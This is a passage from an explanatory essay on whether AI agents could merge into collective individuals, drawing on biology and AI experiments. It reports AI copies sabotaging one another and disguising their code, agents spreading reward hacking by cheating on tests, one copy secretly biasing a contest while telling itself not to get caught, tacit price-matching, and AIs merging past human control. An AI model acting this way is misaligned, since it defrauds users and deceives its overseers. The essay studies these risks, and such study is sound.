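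Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

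The researchers ran this test 120 times for each of several models. With two older models, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98 per cent ended in a truce. The improvement is large, but a truce is an agreement between separate agents, even though the copies had identical weights in every run.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several things that two AIs may or may not share, including weights, context (the text a model is working from), memory and reward. In one example, a single model plays the red, blue and green players in a game, and training rewards each player only for its own success. The players share weights, but training doesn't directly reward red for helping green. Two companies' models could instead take turns as one player, sharing a reward but no weights.

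| Arrangement | Same weights? | Same goal or reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies told to use different programming languages | Yes | No |
| One model playing three rival players | Yes | No |
| Two copies rewarded for solving a problem together | Yes | Yes |
| Two companies' models trained as one player | No | Yes |
| Two companies' models working for competing customers | No | No |

Shared reward is therefore a closer equivalent of relatedness than shared weights are. Developers can set it directly, which makes a common interest easier to create among AI agents than among cells. That common interest is also easier to undo, since a company can rent copies of one model to two competing customers.

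Shared weights make copies behave alike. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares AI copies to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks with one root system. He suggests that similar AIs might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict the others from what it would do itself.

Agents acted alike in some of Anthropic's experiments. In one, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. In a pricing game, sellers matched each other's prices to the penny even after researchers removed every direct channel between them. But acting alike does not always help a group. In a repeated game that rewarded mutual cooperation, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment and all did badly.

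It is also unclear how much today's agents gain from working as a group. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. However, about half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents used a similar amount of computing per flaw.

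Larger groups did worse on a task where the agents had to build on each other's work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents running older models made many conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running two of the newer models avoided this mainly by not editing each other's files.

### How cheating spreads between agents

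Conflict between members is one of the main things that stop a group from becoming an individual, so it matters whether AI groups can keep their members in line. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade code aimed at a particular test and allowed them to stop and report the problem.

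Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The team instructions accounted for some of the cheating. 44 per cent of lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

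Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. When he also planted honest agents that posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because an agent that cheated early could have led its neighbours to cheat. The experiments in which Vaid planted the record himself don't have this problem.

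Policing worked poorly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

Unlike the cheats among slime moulds, Vaid's agents didn't gain offspring by harming their teammates. They copied a method, which harmed the people who wanted working code. The experiments show how easily a group can drift from its instructions, which is a different problem from members competing in ways that harm each other. About four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, so the experiments also show that identical weights don't prevent such drift.

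Two of the experiments give some support to Shulman's idea of restarting from a saved state. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The fresh start removed most of the acquired habit, much as a body that grows from one cell leaves behind most of its parent's mutant cells.

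Training matters too. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one.

None of this tests whether agents can fuse, because each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and could finish without its teammates. The groups therefore met neither of West and colleagues' conditions for an individual.

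### Rivals that merge by agreement

AI systems from rival developers share neither weights nor goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai proposes that they could merge by combining their utility functions, which are numerical scores for how good each outcome is. To do this, two AIs might jointly build a successor with the combined goal, hand over everything they control to it and shut down.

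The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced robots would keep peace among themselves through laws that also protected human property. Dai replies that if AIs can merge, they won't need such laws.

The simplest combined goal is a weighted sum,

*w* × (A's score) + (1 − *w*) × (B's score),

where *w* is the weight on A's goal. Even this needs care. If each score rises by one point for every unit of resources spent on it, a weight of 0.6 makes the successor spend everything on A's goal and nothing on B's. The two would have to agree on a rule for sharing, such as a fixed budget for each goal, as well as on the numbers.

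They would also have to agree on who gets how much. Suppose that they control 100 units between them, that a fight would destroy 20, and that each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40 from fighting, so both gain from any merger that gives each goal between 40 and 60. But if A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, they expect

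0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.6 × 80 = 48.

Together the two agents want 104 units, but there are only 100. Easy merging doesn't help if they disagree about how strong each one is, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength.

A small version of this bargaining took place in Anthropic's programming conflict. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the matter with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to get caught. It won, and the others gave up their own instructions. So AI agents can sometimes reach a binding settlement, even when one of them has biased the terms in its own favour.

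Verification may be harder than bargaining. Each side has to check that the other has revealed its real goals and hasn't kept a copy of itself in reserve, and that the successor will pursue the agreed mixture of goals. Software is easier to inspect than an animal's brain, but an inspector can't simply read a neural network's goals.

If AIs solved this problem, they might have less reason to merge, because the trust that makes a merger possible would also make a treaty possible. Shulman describes how rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The teams would regularly revert to a saved state, so they could visit secret sites without taking home what they learned. He thinks enough such agreements could produce a singleton.

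Human control is another obstacle, as Dai points out. An AI that lets its owner shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to a different owner. As long as companies control their systems, a merger between rival companies' AIs would need the companies' consent.

Unrelated species have merged without any agreement. Rainey (2023), who helped run the experiment with bacterial mats, thinks the partnership that produced the eukaryotic cell probably began loosely and went through a long period of antagonism before the partners began reproducing together.

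Rival AI systems have no such bond, because a developer can replace its model without replacing any model that works with it. According to *How to Count AIs*, what looks like one AI agent is often already several running copies of more than one model. As long as the parts are replaceable, these combinations are more like a legume and its soil bacteria than a cell and its mitochondria.

### Groups that reproduce

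Natural selection can turn groups into individuals only if there are many groups, they differ, and they produce new groups that resemble them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, also from 2023, Rainey argues that the environment can provide these conditions before the groups evolve their own ways of doing so. For example, when bacteria form mats around separate reeds in a pond, the reeds divide them into groups, and a cell that drifts to an empty reed starts a new mat like the one it left.

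Rainey reports an experiment that imposed these conditions on 60 mixed communities of red and green bacteria. Every two days the researchers discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the others. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours persisted, because selection between communities outweighed the green bacteria's faster growth within them.

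A company could treat teams of AI agents in the same way, by shutting down the worst half and copying the best. But in ordinary AI development, developers retrain and update a model and keep the improvements, and the model doesn't produce a population of competing offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes present systems as having "persistence without descent".

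Businesses come closer, since they vary and compete, though they don't ordinarily reproduce either. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit new people and run a firm much like the original. Competition could then favour whole combinations of people and AI that are good at reproducing themselves.

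He is mainly interested in people and AI fusing with each other. In 2025, he and Michael Hochberg proposed that the two might become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises one version, in which people provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the information hub. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a passage describing a hypothetical worldwide AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function".

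According to Rainey's 2026 paper, such a system could change which people have the most children, but the combination of people and AI would have no offspring of its own. He sees two ways the combination could begin to reproduce. AI systems might start to reproduce by themselves and form lasting partnerships with people, or each child might receive an AI copied from those its parents used. In either case, he warns, people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

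How likely this is remains open. Rainey wrote in 2023 that such partnerships "can be readily envisaged", but he thought it highly improbable that humans would evolve colonies like those of bees. His latest paper sets out how biologists could recognise a transition, though the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual* (2026) stresses that it doesn't predict one.

Other biologists think AI itself may soon evolve. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry point to programs that improve their own learning rules or deploy themselves, and propose controls on AI replication (2026 paper; abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes the danger in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Even if Müller and his colleagues are right, evolving AI systems wouldn't necessarily form groups that evolve as units.

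Nor would selection between groups leave a single agent, because it needs rival groups to work on.

### Fusion by design

The biggest difference between AI agents and cells or insects is that someone designs AI agents. *Design for an Individual* calls natural selection "famously short-sighted". Selection can't favour a change that harms members now and benefits them only after the group has become an individual, and selection on the group can't help much until the group exists as a unit.

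Engineers can skip that gap because they can give a set of agents one memory and one reward, and remove their ability to work alone, without waiting for a population of groups to evolve. This is the best reason to think that fusion is more likely among AI agents than the low rates in biology suggest.

Building such a system well is harder. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) write in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that when a designer aligns agents' incentives by hand, the group tends to be brittle and to cope poorly with new situations. The usual alternative is a controller that learns which agent to use for each part of a task. But the controller can't learn this until the agents are good at something, and the agents can't learn useful skills until they get some signal of what the controller needs.

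Intelligent parts make the problem worse because they are more useful but harder to control. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that parts repeatedly became simpler in past transitions. If that holds for AI, a fused system may work best with fairly simple agents. Dai's argument, however, is about agents capable enough to negotiate a merger.

Developers have already begun to train agents to work as parts of a larger system. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinator made them more likely to defer to other agents. He also warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

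But designers can fuse only the agents they control. Within one company's system, fusion is much more likely than biology would suggest, if the company wants it. The company may prefer separate agents, which are easier to replace when one fails and easier to rent to different customers. Fusing agents that belong to competing companies would still require an agreement or a takeover.
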